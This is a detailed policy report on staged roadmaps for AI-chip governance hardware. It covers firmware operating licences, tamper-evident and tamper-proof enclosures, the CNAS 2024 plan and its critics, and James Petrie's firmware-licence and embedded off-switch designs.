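# Staged roadmaps from firmware checks to purpose-built governance hardware in AI chips

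## What firmware, added hardware and new chips can each enforce

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for training and running AI models. The best known are data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) from the American company Nvidia. AI chips are a natural target for regulation because developers of the most capable models use tens of thousands of them, and a few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, dominate their design and manufacture. They are also physical objects that somebody has to make, sell and install, which makes them harder to copy than data or algorithms.

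The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but at the end of 2024 neither exporters nor officials had a reliable way to know who held a chip after export, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Inspections would only partly help. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted from prohibited computation, whereas inspectors enforcing a nuclear treaty can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium.

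Some checks can run on or beside the chip itself. Some of these are retrofits, meaning software, firmware or extra parts added to a chip or server after it is designed or sold. Others need governance silicon, meaning circuits that designers put into a chip to verify or restrict its use. A staged roadmap begins with retrofits and ends with governance silicon.

### The security features behind the proposals

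Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a chip and its helper processors. Manufacturers normally sign it cryptographically, so that altered code fails a signature check. Secure boot performs this check at start-up and lets the chip run only firmware signed by an authorised party. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that ordinary personal computers have secure boot. Rollback protection uses a stored version number to stop a chip from loading older firmware. Once that number has gone up, the owner cannot return to an earlier version, even though the manufacturer's signature on it is still genuine. Without this protection, an owner could bring back a repaired flaw or remove a new restriction by reinstalling old firmware.

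Remote attestation is a signed statement from a chip that proves its identity and the firmware or software it has loaded. In a commercial example from the trade magazine dotmagazine (2026), a customer's scheduling software requests a signed report that includes the current firmware version before it sends sensitive work to a GPU cluster. Confidential computing is hardware isolation that protects data while it is being processed and lets the chip attest to its environment. The isolated area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). A company that rents chips in someone else's data centre can use confidential computing to run a model there without letting the host's administrators read the model.

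An attestation can be trusted only if the key that signs it stays secret. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists the assumptions this requires, including that nobody with physical access can cheaply extract the chip's root secret and that the manufacturer does not know the signing keys. A cloud customer can probably accept those assumptions, but a government that has to rely on attestations from chips designed in a rival country may not.

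An operating licence is a signed permission that expires, and the chip stops or slows down without a valid one. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock functions already built into a processor.

A tamper-evident device is built so that physical interference leaves a lasting trace that an inspector can find, as with the seals used to monitor nuclear material. A tamper-responsive device erases its keys or disables itself when it detects interference, as some of IBM's commercial security modules do.

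Manufacturers designed most of these features to protect an owner's data from outsiders. In governance, the possible attacker is the owner, who has the chip in hand and plenty of time. O'Gara and colleagues therefore distinguish three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to being caught. In a covert one, they will spend heavily but still want to avoid being caught. In an open one, they will spend heavily and do not care whether they are caught.

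### Verification and enforcement

Verification proves what a chip did, while enforcement stops it from doing something. The two have very different hardware requirements, but they are easy to confuse because both may use the same keys and signed reports.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the clearest account of the difference. A developer can use confidential computing to produce a hard-to-falsify record of a training run, but this doesn't prevent the developer from later running other software that has no checks. Even a genuine record of one run doesn't cover what unreported chips were doing, so a verifier also needs a way to count the chips.

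Verification and binding promises about future use also need different physical protection. For verification, Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient, as long as interference with a large number of devices could not go unnoticed. They reason that a state which still claims to honour an agreement has a reason to avoid leaving traces. That reason disappears once the state openly abandons the agreement, and a broken seal will not slow it down. A binding promise about future use therefore requires tamper-responsive hardware, which would permanently disable the accelerator before anyone could bypass the rule.

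As an intermediate option, firmware could require a periodic operating licence, which the issuer could renew only after auditors had received satisfactory evidence about the chip's past use. Verification software would supply the evidence, and the firmware would impose the sanction if the licence was not renewed. This would require no new circuits, but its effectiveness would depend on how well the firmware resists tampering by the chip's owner.

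The early stages mostly offer verification rather than enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by function and readiness. The enforcement tools it rates as deployable today are administrative: export controls, reporting duties for large training runs, and cloud providers' power to suspend customers. It rates hardware off-switches and remote disablement as still needing research and development.

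### Four places for a check

Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to modify an accelerator, which correspond to four places where a check can sit.

| Place | Who must cooperate | How soon | Opponent it may withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the host computer | The operator who runs it; outside firms can write it | Soonest | A company under domestic law |
| Firmware on the chip | The maker of the chip or component, who must sign the update | Perhaps a year for a simple licence, if the chip has the right features | A company, or a covert opponent without specialised laboratories |
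| A part added to the server | The server's owner and a manufacturer, not necessarily the chip's designer | After development, but without waiting for a new chip generation | A covert opponent, if the enclosure is good and inspectors visit |
| Circuits in the chip | The chip's designer, from an early stage | Years | Possibly an open opponent, if tamper response works |

**Software** would run on the ordinary processors that manage the accelerators. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, hardware keys sign a record of the software loaded at the start and a temporary key, which in turn signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check that the training run happened as claimed. In April 2025, Nvidia's early version of confidential computing covered only a single server, far too little for a frontier training run. That limit may be out of date, since CRN's *5 Ways AI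 Chips Are Accelerating Security Advancements* (2026) links to news of Nvidia promoting the feature for a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72.

Physical access is the harder problem. Petrie and Aarne doubt that such software would withstand sophisticated actors with unsupervised access to the machines, but they think it may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. They compare such an effort to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which involved dozens of employees. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to the same task and keep them quiet more easily than a company could.

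**Firmware** runs on the chip itself, where signals are harder to interfere with, and secure boot keeps out unsigned replacements. Firmware can also restrict how chips are used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an update, combined with rollback protection, that blocks training across more than 16 GPUs. Because the manufacturer must sign its firmware, it can veto an update, although several companies make the components on an accelerator board and a regulator might need the cooperation of only one. Secure boot can be attacked physically, and outsiders find it hard to confirm what firmware on a proprietary chip does. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Ansari considers those counters a weak basis for governance because they were built for debugging and are accessible through firmware.

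**Added hardware** could plug into a spare slot or replace an existing component. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which handles the traffic between servers and so can monitor much of any large training run. Amazon already fits its own network cards in Nvidia racks, so the swap is practical. But an owner may find it easier to separate an added part from the accelerator than to alter the accelerator itself. A secure enclosure around both would help, but existing anti-tamper techniques come largely from smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and has to shed the heat. A false-alarm rate that is negligible for one chip could also repeatedly interrupt a cluster of thousands.

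**Circuits in the chip** offer the best security and view of the workload. Because the check is part of the chip's design, nobody can divert a batch of chips before it is installed. These circuits are still not tamper-proof. Ansari accepts that state laboratories could defeat the protections on individual chips, but argues that such work does not scale to thousands of them. He worries more about a back door inserted during design or manufacture, which would reach every chip in a production run. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available countermeasures in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* and found that none is sufficient alone. The risk of a back door therefore remains a major reason for distrust between states, even though purpose-built chips remove some others.

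### Why the proposals come in stages

Even if circuits built into the chip are the best option, waiting for them would leave many accelerators hard to govern for years. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding changes to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take several more years to drop out of frontier work. Chips already installed can't be redesigned, and manufacturers keep selling accelerators without the new features in the meantime. O'Gara and colleagues regard retrofits as especially valuable because every year of delay adds to the stock of chips that are hard to govern. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts a transition in which older chips run for years with limited guarantees or none.

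Ansari argues that governments can impose hardware requirements only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. He thinks the mechanisms a treaty would most need may take about as long to develop as that concentration lasts. He suggests adapting the existing counters now for cooperative domestic providers, and developing enclosed security processors for international use.

This is a reasonable case for starting early, but it does not show that an early step leads to a later one, or that the early step is harmless if no later step follows.

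### Three questions for a staged roadmap

**Does the early step build trust and infrastructure that the later step uses?** Petrie and Aarne think software could serve as a test bed, because automated checks written for it would probably carry over to dedicated hardware with access to the same information. It would be evidence in favour if a later stage ran on the code, keys, servers or inspection routines of the earlier one, or if buyers who accepted a mild check then agreed to a stricter one. It would be evidence against if the later stage had to start afresh, or if an early measure put buyers off the whole idea. The standard warning is the Clipper chip, a 1990s telecommunications chip from the US National Security Agency with a built-in back door for government access. Objections to its privacy and security flaws kept it from being widely adopted, and anyone proposing similar measures for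 AI chips still has to explain how they differ.

A staged roadmap could lock in a weak early design if products, rules and habits grow up around it. Ansari fears that weak measures could create a false sense of security and so delay stronger ones. Signs of lock-in would be a law that names one technique, a later standard that keeps a known weakness for compatibility, or a regulator who treats the first stage as the finished job. Review dates, replaceable rules and actual upgrades would be evidence against lock-in.

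Later stages carry this risk too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after production but can repair some firmware flaws. A rushed circuit could therefore outlast a poor firmware check. CNAS wants adjustable limits for a similar reason, so that policy does not fix one approach for an entire hardware generation. Replacing accelerators frequently reduces the problem, but only if the next generation changes the design.

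**Do on-chip controls push rival states to build their own supply chains sooner?** Tracking and remote disablement give a rival state an obvious reason to want to design and make AI chips without parts or tools from the governing states. Whether on-chip controls would speed up or slow down that effort is disputed. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which excessively strict export controls speed up a rival's own innovation, while lax ones invite evasion. CNAS accepts that blanket controls encourage foreign firms to drop American suppliers, but expects well-designed on-chip mechanisms to reduce that pressure by allowing narrower controls.

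It is also the hardest of the three to measure. China was investing heavily in its own chips before anyone proposed governance features for American ones, so a rise in Chinese production after a new rule is weak evidence that the rule caused it. Better evidence would be officials or buyers citing a specific measure as their reason for cancelling orders, banning purchases or committing funds soon after it took effect. Continued purchases of the governed chips would count against the claim, as would domestic production that followed its earlier trend.

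## The CNAS plan of 2024: firmware licences first, tamper-proof chips later

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* is an early staged roadmap for AI chips. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote it in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank. It came out in January 2024, fifteen months after the United States first imposed broad controls on exports of AI chips to China, and it started from two problems with those controls. They had to cover many buyers to be effective, which cost American firms sales, and smugglers were still getting chips into China. CNAS proposed building some of the controls into the chips, so that officials could change the rules for exported chips through a software update.

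The plan would apply first to export enforcement and later to international agreements on AI. An operating licence would deal with owners who had obtained chips in breach of an export agreement or refused a legally required check.

### From a firmware update to a security module

In the first step, manufacturers would supply firmware with an early form of operating licence for chips bound for countries where buyers are likely to pass them on illegally. Its terms would follow those of the export licence, the government's permission for the sale. *Digitizing Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the usual methods of enforcement as checks on the buyer before a licence is granted and inspections afterwards. An operating licence would add a penalty on the machine itself. CNAS recommended it as an extra precaution for exports that the government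 already planned to allow.

The second step is to make the devices tamper-evident. CNAS considered this "promising and relatively feasible", and sufficient wherever inspectors can occasionally visit. Later generations of chips would move towards tamper-proofing, which would make visits less necessary. CNAS uses "tamper-proof enclosure" to mean a housing that nobody can get through to modify the chip without disabling it.

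At the end of the roadmap, every high-performance data-centre chip would contain a hardened security module, a protected circuit that controls whether the rest of the chip can run. The module would let the chip run only if its firmware and software were genuine and up to date and, where required, the chip had its own current operating licence. Owners would therefore have to install security updates to keep their chips running. Governments could require the module years before they needed it and leave the licensing function switched off until then.

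CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of technical work. If they had started on the day of publication, they would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028. Current chips already had some of the module's components, and CNAS expected physical protection to be the main difficulty. Other researchers were less sure that a solution was near. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a research agenda published six months later, still listed as unanswered how secure existing tamper protection is and how to reconcile it with the performance of high-end accelerators.

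### One export in three settings

O'Gara and colleagues took their minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings from the CNAS plan, which uses them to determine how much security an export needs. In a case from the follow-up paper that CNAS published in December 2024, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. An export of the same number of chips to Malaysia can illustrate how the CNAS plan would work.

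If the buyer is an established cloud company, the setting is probably minimally adversarial. The company might be tempted to resell some machines to a prohibited customer, but it would not spend much on breaking the firmware and would badly want to avoid getting caught. A firmware licence is enough here, because an exporter that learns of a resale can stop renewing the licences, which shuts down the resold chips. The licence does not help the exporter detect resales, so CNAS said that its mechanisms would need a system for tracking who owns each chip.

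A front company for a Chinese AI developer would create a covertly adversarial setting. It could pay specialists to get around the firmware, so the exporter would need tamper-evident chips and inspections. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an earlier proposal for verifying rules on AI training, argues that most hardware attacks damage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection. Inspectors could therefore choose chips at random, match their serial numbers and look for damage, instead of examining every server. If the company had moved or opened 120 of the 2,400 chips, an inspector who examined 50 would have about a 92% chance of picking at least one of them. If it had moved or opened only 24, the chance would be about 40%.

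Whether those odds deter the company depends on the penalty. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verifying AI agreements, takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell the rule that cheating is deterred when the probability of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. The penalty has to be only slightly larger than the gain if the probability is 92%, but two and a half times as large if it is 40%.

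According to CNAS's follow-up paper, a shell company typically costs a few thousand dollars to set up, while investigators can need years to uncover what it does. A smuggler who uses one may work in secret and still have little to lose from discovery, so a seal that records tampering would be a poor deterrent. The second step therefore works best against buyers with a lasting business to protect, and the exporter would have to establish that before shipping. Inspectors would also have to keep visiting, because in the Malaysian case the chips were in place when inspectors came.

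The setting becomes openly adversarial if the chips reach a state laboratory that refuses inspections and does not care whether its tampering is discovered. A seal that shows tampering would not deter such a laboratory, so the licence check has to withstand a long and expensive attack. This requires the tamper-proofing of the third step. Until manufacturers can supply it, on-chip mechanisms give officials no good reason to approve an export if they expect the chips to reach such a laboratory.

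### Export access as payment for security

Chip companies would have to do most of this work, and they have little commercial reason to develop a feature that limits their own products. CNAS therefore proposed an "advance export market commitment", modelled on government guarantees of a market for vaccines that have not yet been developed. The Commerce Department would promise chip firms future access to export markets if they built a specified set of security features. It could promise to relax its presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China, to replace broad controls with narrower ones on particular users and uses, or not to extend controls to new countries. CNAS thought such promises could motivate the firms without public money because export restrictions had cost them so much revenue.

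The government would still give up some control over where chips go. The bargain also requires the two sides to trust each other for several years. A firm that has spent four years on a security module cannot be sure that the next administration will honour the promise. If the module turns out to be weak, the government cannot recall the chips it has allowed to be exported. The promise also loses its value if the government relaxes the controls for an unrelated reason.

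A second recommendation tied individual export licences to the security of the device, so that Commerce would permit exports to progressively riskier places as the hardware became more secure. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would run red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its flaws, and would pay outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. CNAS suggested beginning with a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing AI chips. The prize would be useful even if the rest of the plan failed, since cloud customers depend on many of the same features. It would not show whether a chip could withstand attack by a state, which would have good reason to keep any flaws it found secret.

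Later proposals offered the industry less. In December 2024 CNAS suggested that a defined set of features should exempt hardware from new restrictions, but it did not repeat its earlier idea of relaxing the presumption of denial. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* goes further, proposing that the Commerce Department let some less trusted countries import additional chips, up to an existing limit of 1,700, only if those chips have a new "High Security" certificate. Secure chips would only keep their existing access, while less secure ones would lose it. This is less risky for the government, but it motivates chip firms with the threat of lost sales, whereas the original plan offered them a new market.

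### Whether the early steps are useful in themselves

CNAS claimed that the intermediate stages could be useful before the final hardware was ready. This is plausible for the firmware licence if the exports would have happened anyway. A weak licence on a chip that was going to Malaysia regardless is better than none, provided that officials do not reduce their other checks because of it.

The plan's incentives make that condition hard to keep. If officials approve a sale because the chip has a firmware licence, a weak licence puts chips in places they would not otherwise have reached. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes a stronger design for future chips, warns that firmware licences could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks. Officials could prevent the mistake by strictly applying CNAS's own rule of matching security to the setting, but they would be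 under pressure from companies that wanted the sale and often would not know who the real buyer was.

Some of the work in the first step would carry over to the last. With the security module, somebody would have to issue a separate licence for each chip, renew it on time, keep track of owners and handle disputes. A firmware scheme would give manufacturers and officials practice in all of this. Inspectors could also use the ownership records to decide where to go in the second step. The firmware would help much less with the physical side of the plan, since engineers would have to develop seals and enclosures separately, and CNAS expected these to take the most time.

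Inspections may also last longer than the roadmap implies. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect that even a purpose-built secure enclosure would not be perfectly tamper-proof at first, so some inspections would still be needed. Aarne was also the lead author of the CNAS plan. If he is right, the second step's inspection system is a lasting part of the scheme and therefore a better investment than a stopgap.

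The plan also risks lock-in. The security module would force owners to install corrected firmware, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a flaw in the module's circuits could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. In December 2024, CNAS acknowledged that mechanisms rushed out without research and testing might force acute trade-offs between security and usability. By then it was also recommending a different first step, giving location verification as an example of something the government could implement immediately. In this method, the delay in a chip's replies to servers at known places shows roughly how far away the chip can be. It could reveal that the chips had left Malaysia, which a licence alone could not.

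### Objections from 2024

In April 2024 the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) published a critique of the CNAS plan and of a working paper on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms from RAND, an American research institute. He found the two proposals similar. In both, the chip would verify a signed licence before running a job, then report its use to the licence issuer. Rohlf compared this to digital rights management, which publishers use to stop customers from copying films and software.

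Rohlf's main argument is about how the effort of an attack grows with the number of chips. If every chip runs the same flawed firmware, an attacker who finds the flaw can use it on all of them, and defeating 2,400 chips takes little more work than defeating one. If the attacker has to extract a different secret from each chip with special equipment, the work grows with every chip. Rohlf therefore thinks a mechanism has to be nearly perfect to have long-term value. He also expects repairs to be difficult, because the adversary holds the device.

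CNAS would repair firmware flaws through compulsory updates. An owner who refuses an update loses the operating licence, and the chip stops working. This works only if the flaw leaves the licence check intact, because an owner who can bypass the check no longer needs a licence and can ignore the update. Compulsory updates would still protect chips whose owners had not yet used the flaw, so finding flaws quickly matters, and this is a strong reason to red-team early.

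CNAS had cited the iPhone as evidence that on-chip security can work. Rohlf agreed that the phone's security processor had largely held up in recent years, but replied that people trying to defeat an export control would invest far more than people trying to unlock a phone. CNAS had already acknowledged that commercial security features generally lack defences against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and had asked for investment in stronger ones. They disagree about whether that investment can succeed, and no public test had settled the question in 2024.

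Rohlf also argued that the mechanisms offer no protection unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has them, because an adversary will buy or make GPUs that don't. He noted that China had signalled plans to start at least 18 semiconductor projects in 2024. CNAS would reply that a small number of allied countries contain the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips, so few governments need to agree. Their agreement would cover new chips from those countries, but not older chips or Chinese ones. Still, Rohlf's claim seems too strong, because an adversary who has to rely on uncontrolled chips is worse off if those chips are slower or scarce.

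*Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites the RAND paper, whose lead author is Kulp, for a different warning, that built-in enforcement creates risks of adversarial use. A hostile party that gained control of licensing could shut down lawful owners' chips, and a foreign customer might fear the same from the American government. CNAS addressed part of this concern by ruling out secret monitoring and back doors. Its follow-up paper also described an offline licence that authorises a fixed amount of work and runs down as the chip performs it. The owner would know how much computing was left, but the issuer could still refuse to grant another licence.

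RAND and CNAS also emphasised different purposes for the mechanisms. The online reference site EA Crux Project quotes RAND describing them as a complement to export controls, not a substitute, whereas CNAS hoped they would reduce the need for broad controls. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim later argued for a third option in a CNAS commentary, *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*. If the chips stay in data centres run by American or allied companies, the provider can cut off a customer without any licence on the chip, and the customer never gets physical access to attack it.

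### What had become of the recommendations by late 2026

The plan's central request to the White House was an executive order creating a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to get the mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre chips. There is no public sign that such a group exists, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have made any advance export market commitments. The department had shown interest before the plan came out, when it asked in October 2023 for proposals on exempting chips whose hardware could limit the training of large AI models. In December 2024 CNAS was still asking for conditional licensing and government research money.

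Research outside the chip companies has gone further, though largely without the NIST coordination that CNAS wanted. The British research agency ARIA commissioned Aarne and Petrie's 2025 work on secure enclosures and the processors inside them. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited both the CNAS and RAND papers when it called for more research. Funding is low for hardware development. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* puts the total for projects on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the family of designs that Aarne and Petrie describe, at about $4 million. It also describes companies' incentives to adopt these designs as weak.

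Nvidia has developed software for verifying where its chips are, which partly meets the recommendation that chip firms move early. Congress has taken up the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification for exported chips. Both the software and the bill are closer to CNAS's revised first step of December 2024 than to the firmware licence that began the original roadmap.

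## Petrie's two designs: a firmware licence and an off-switch built into the chip

CNAS described what an operating licence should achieve but gave little detail on how a chip would check one. James Petrie has since worked this out for both ends of the roadmap. In 2024 he designed a licence that manufacturers could add to existing chips through a firmware update, and in 2025 he designed an off-switch, built into new chips, that repeats the licence check in thousands of places. Petrie is a former Intel firmware engineer who now leads work on compute security at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, according to *James Petrie*, a profile by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Because the two designs share an author and a purpose, comparing them shows how much of an early step a later one could reuse.

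### How the firmware licence works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, looked for the simplest workable version of "offline licensing", an idea that CNAS and RAND had both outlined. The chip needs no network connection because the licence is a small file that someone can bring to it.

The design relies on secure boot, rollback protection and a memory that keeps its contents without power and is hard for the owner to alter. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists the first two. Petrie infers that the chip also has the protected memory, since rollback protection must store a version number there. Public documents do not show how much of that memory is free.

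Each licence contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second, a plausible speed for a data-centre GPU. He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. The firmware needs no information about what the chip is computing.

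The protocol runs as follows:

1. The owner collects the identity numbers of the chips and sends them to the regulator, by email or through a web portal. The regulator may also ask where the chips are and what they are for.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for each chip with its private key. The manufacturer can distribute the licences from its existing servers but cannot create them.
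3. The owner loads the licence into the chip's memory. If the data centre has no internet connection, staff can carry the file in on a storage device.
4. When the chip starts, secure boot checks the firmware. The firmware then checks that the regulator's signature is genuine, that the licence is for this chip, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the licence number is higher than any the chip has already used.
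5. If the licence passes, the firmware permanently records its number and adds the allowance to a meter. The chip works normally while the meter counts down.
6. At zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence in memory. If there is none, the chip reports an error and does no more work until the owner supplies one.

An owner can avoid interruptions by storing the next licence early, but a large store of licences would keep the chips running after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie therefore suggests that, before granting more licences, regulators ask for an attestation that earlier ones have run out.

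The chip can slow down at expiry instead of stopping completely. In RAND's version, as Ansari reports, it falls to 1% of its normal performance, so 2,400 unlicensed chips would do the work of 24. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated gentler restrictions on a model of Nvidia's A100. Cutting one memory resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%. They prefer gradual limits because a full shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip. That is a good reason when the threat is a misbehaving AI model, but it matters less for smuggling, where an 80% cut would leave 2,400 chips doing the work of 480.

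### Choosing a licence period

Suppose the regulator issues 90-day licences and a chip is diverted at a random point in its licence period. The licence has between 0 and 90 days left, so the chip keeps running for 45 days on average. This assumes that the chip runs continuously, has no spare licence, and gets no renewal after the diversion. The same arithmetic gives the following figures for other licence periods.

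| Licence period | Average running time after diversion | Licences per chip over five years | Renewals per day for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 261 | 1,429 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 61 | 333 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 20 | 111 |
| 365 days | 183 days | 5 | 27 |

Short licence periods mean operators have to handle more renewals and have less time to fix a fault in the licensing system before chips stop. One stopped chip can interrupt a training job that runs across thousands of others.

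Shorter licence periods also use more of the chip's protected memory. Petrie would record used licences in one-time memory, whose bits can change only once, and guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If each licence takes one bit, 20 licences would probably fit but 261 might not. Restarts increase the number of licences needed, because the unused part of a licence is lost when the chip loses power. A chip that restarted every 30 days would need about 61 licences over five years, even if each one was valid for 90 days.

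Losing the licence at power-off does help against smuggling, because a smuggler has to unplug a chip to ship it, which makes its current licence worthless. The 45-day average therefore applies to a chip that changes hands while running, for instance when a data centre secretly rents it to a prohibited customer. A shipped chip could run only on spare licences, and a single 90-day spare would give it 90 days. Legitimate operators would also want spares, because they lose a licence at every restart. A regulator who allows spares for their sake gives up much of the benefit of a short licence period.

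The average also understates how long a diverted chip could run, because smugglers can choose their timing and inspectors may be slow. Someone planning a diversion would wait until just after a renewal and get nearly the full 90 days. If inspectors took 180 days to notice, and the owner kept renewing through false applications until then, the chip would run for an average of 225 days with 90-day licences and 195 days with 30-day ones. The shorter licences would triple the paperwork but cut only 30 days, so where inspections are rare, spending on more frequent visits would probably achieve more.

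Petrie also wants regulators to be able to withhold licences widely if an AI system shows very dangerous capabilities. With 90-day licences and evenly spread renewals, half of the chips would still be running 45 days after the regulator stopped signing. Licences would have to last days rather than months to stop chips quickly enough in an emergency.

### Getting the firmware onto chips

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a more robust version six, and deployment up to a year. He thought the work was probably simpler than developing the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its graphics cards in 2021, which had to distinguish between kinds of workload.

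New chips could leave the factory with the licensing firmware installed and older versions blocked. Owners of existing chips would need a reason to install it. A government could compel them or make the update a condition of easy approval for future purchases, and a manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. After the update, an attestation would have to confirm that the chip could no longer return to its old firmware. If a later release had a flaw, chips that had not moved past it could still run it, so testing before each release is very important.

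None of this can happen without the manufacturer's signature, and NVIDIA, the largest manufacturer, is opposed. It wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," arguing that such controls would help hackers and hostile actors. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described the operating licence as a proposal.

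### An off-switch in thousands of places

A single on-chip check is vulnerable to well-equipped attackers. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie proposes distributing the check among thousands of small "security blocks". Each block controls a simple operation that the chip needs, such as an addition or the routing of data. When a block's allowance reaches zero, it stops performing that operation and the chip's results become faulty. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie aims to reverse the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker needs to succeed only once.

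The licence exchange is also different. Each block generates a random number, called a nonce, and the chip passes it to the owner, who sends it to the regulator. The regulator signs a reply that is valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature using a public key that the designer wired into the circuit, then increases its allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. In the main version, the blocks hold no secret that an attacker could extract. The chip stops when the replies stop, so the regulator doesn't need to get a signal to a hidden chip to turn it off.

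Petrie estimates that each block needs just under 40,000 transistors, based on a compact signature-checking circuit with fewer than 9,000 logic gates that earlier researchers had built. Ten thousand blocks would then use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The blocks use standard components, and chip designers routinely add circuits from outside suppliers. The paper gives the overhead as chip area and reports no prototype, simulation or measured effect on speed.

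Petrie suggests putting blocks where the chip's timing has some slack, but nobody has shown that thousands of them would fit into a commercial design without slowing it. Their reliability is also untested. A cluster of 10,000 chips would contain 100 million blocks, and if one block in a million wrongly rejected a valid licence, each renewal would produce about 100 faults. The redundancy also depends on the blocks not all sharing the same flaw. Petrie would therefore mix several block designs on each chip, including some that use no cryptography, but this mix would make the chip harder to design and to license.

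In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, Forzani (2026) goes beyond estimates by writing a kill switch in the detailed code from which engineers produce circuits and testing it with two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The switch accepted genuine commands and rejected repeated ones. It would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area, and it took about 1,376 clock cycles to authenticate a command, which is under a millionth of a second at 1.7 billion cycles per second. This is good evidence that authentication on a chip can be small and fast. But the switch is a single module that stores a secret key and waits for a command, so the test provides little evidence about whether thousands of independent blocks would work together or resist tampering by an owner with a laboratory.

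Petrie's employer, the Future of Life Institute, also claims to have prototyped ways to shut down AI at the hardware level. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, said so in *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), but gave no technical details. The prototype might contain Petrie's blocks, or it might be closer to the demonstrations on existing hardware that the institute presented with the company Mithril Security in *Hardware-Backed Compute Governance* (2023).

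### What the off-switch could reuse

In 2024 Petrie expected the two stages to use licences with the same structure, so that one approval process could serve both. His later design only partly matches that expectation.

| Part | Firmware licence | Embedded off-switch | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence format | Chip identity, licence number, cycle allowance | Signed reply to one block's nonce | The idea of a signed allowance, but not the file |
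| Key management | Private key with the regulator; public key in the firmware | Private key with the regulator; public key in the circuit | Rules for storing and using the private key |
| Issuing authority | Regulator approves owners in advance | Regulator approves owners, then answers each request | Staff, ownership records and approval rules |
| Delivery | A file sent to the owner | A request from the chip and a reply | Contacts and channels, with far more traffic |
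| Legal basis | Duty to run only licensed chips | The same duty | All of it, if the law does not specify firmware |
| Record of used licences | One-time memory | None in the main version | Nothing |
| Metering and halting | Firmware code | Thousands of circuits | Nothing |

The change of format would require the regulator to sign far more licences. With a million chips on 90-day licences, the firmware scheme needs about 11,000 signatures per day. For the off-switch, Petrie allows for 36 trillion licences in five years, or about 230,000 signatures per second. That is roughly what a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use at two licences per block per day. A regulator could buy enough machines to do this, but an office that approves applications by email would have to build a new service. It could still use its existing decisions and ownership records.

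The off-switch would also make restarts harder. A chip with the firmware licence can start from a spare licence stored in its memory, while a chip with the off-switch needs fresh replies every time. This prevents owners from saving unused licences for later. But after a power cut at an isolated data centre, staff would have to get requests out and replies back in before any chip could work. Petrie suggests doing this by satellite link or by physically transporting storage devices.

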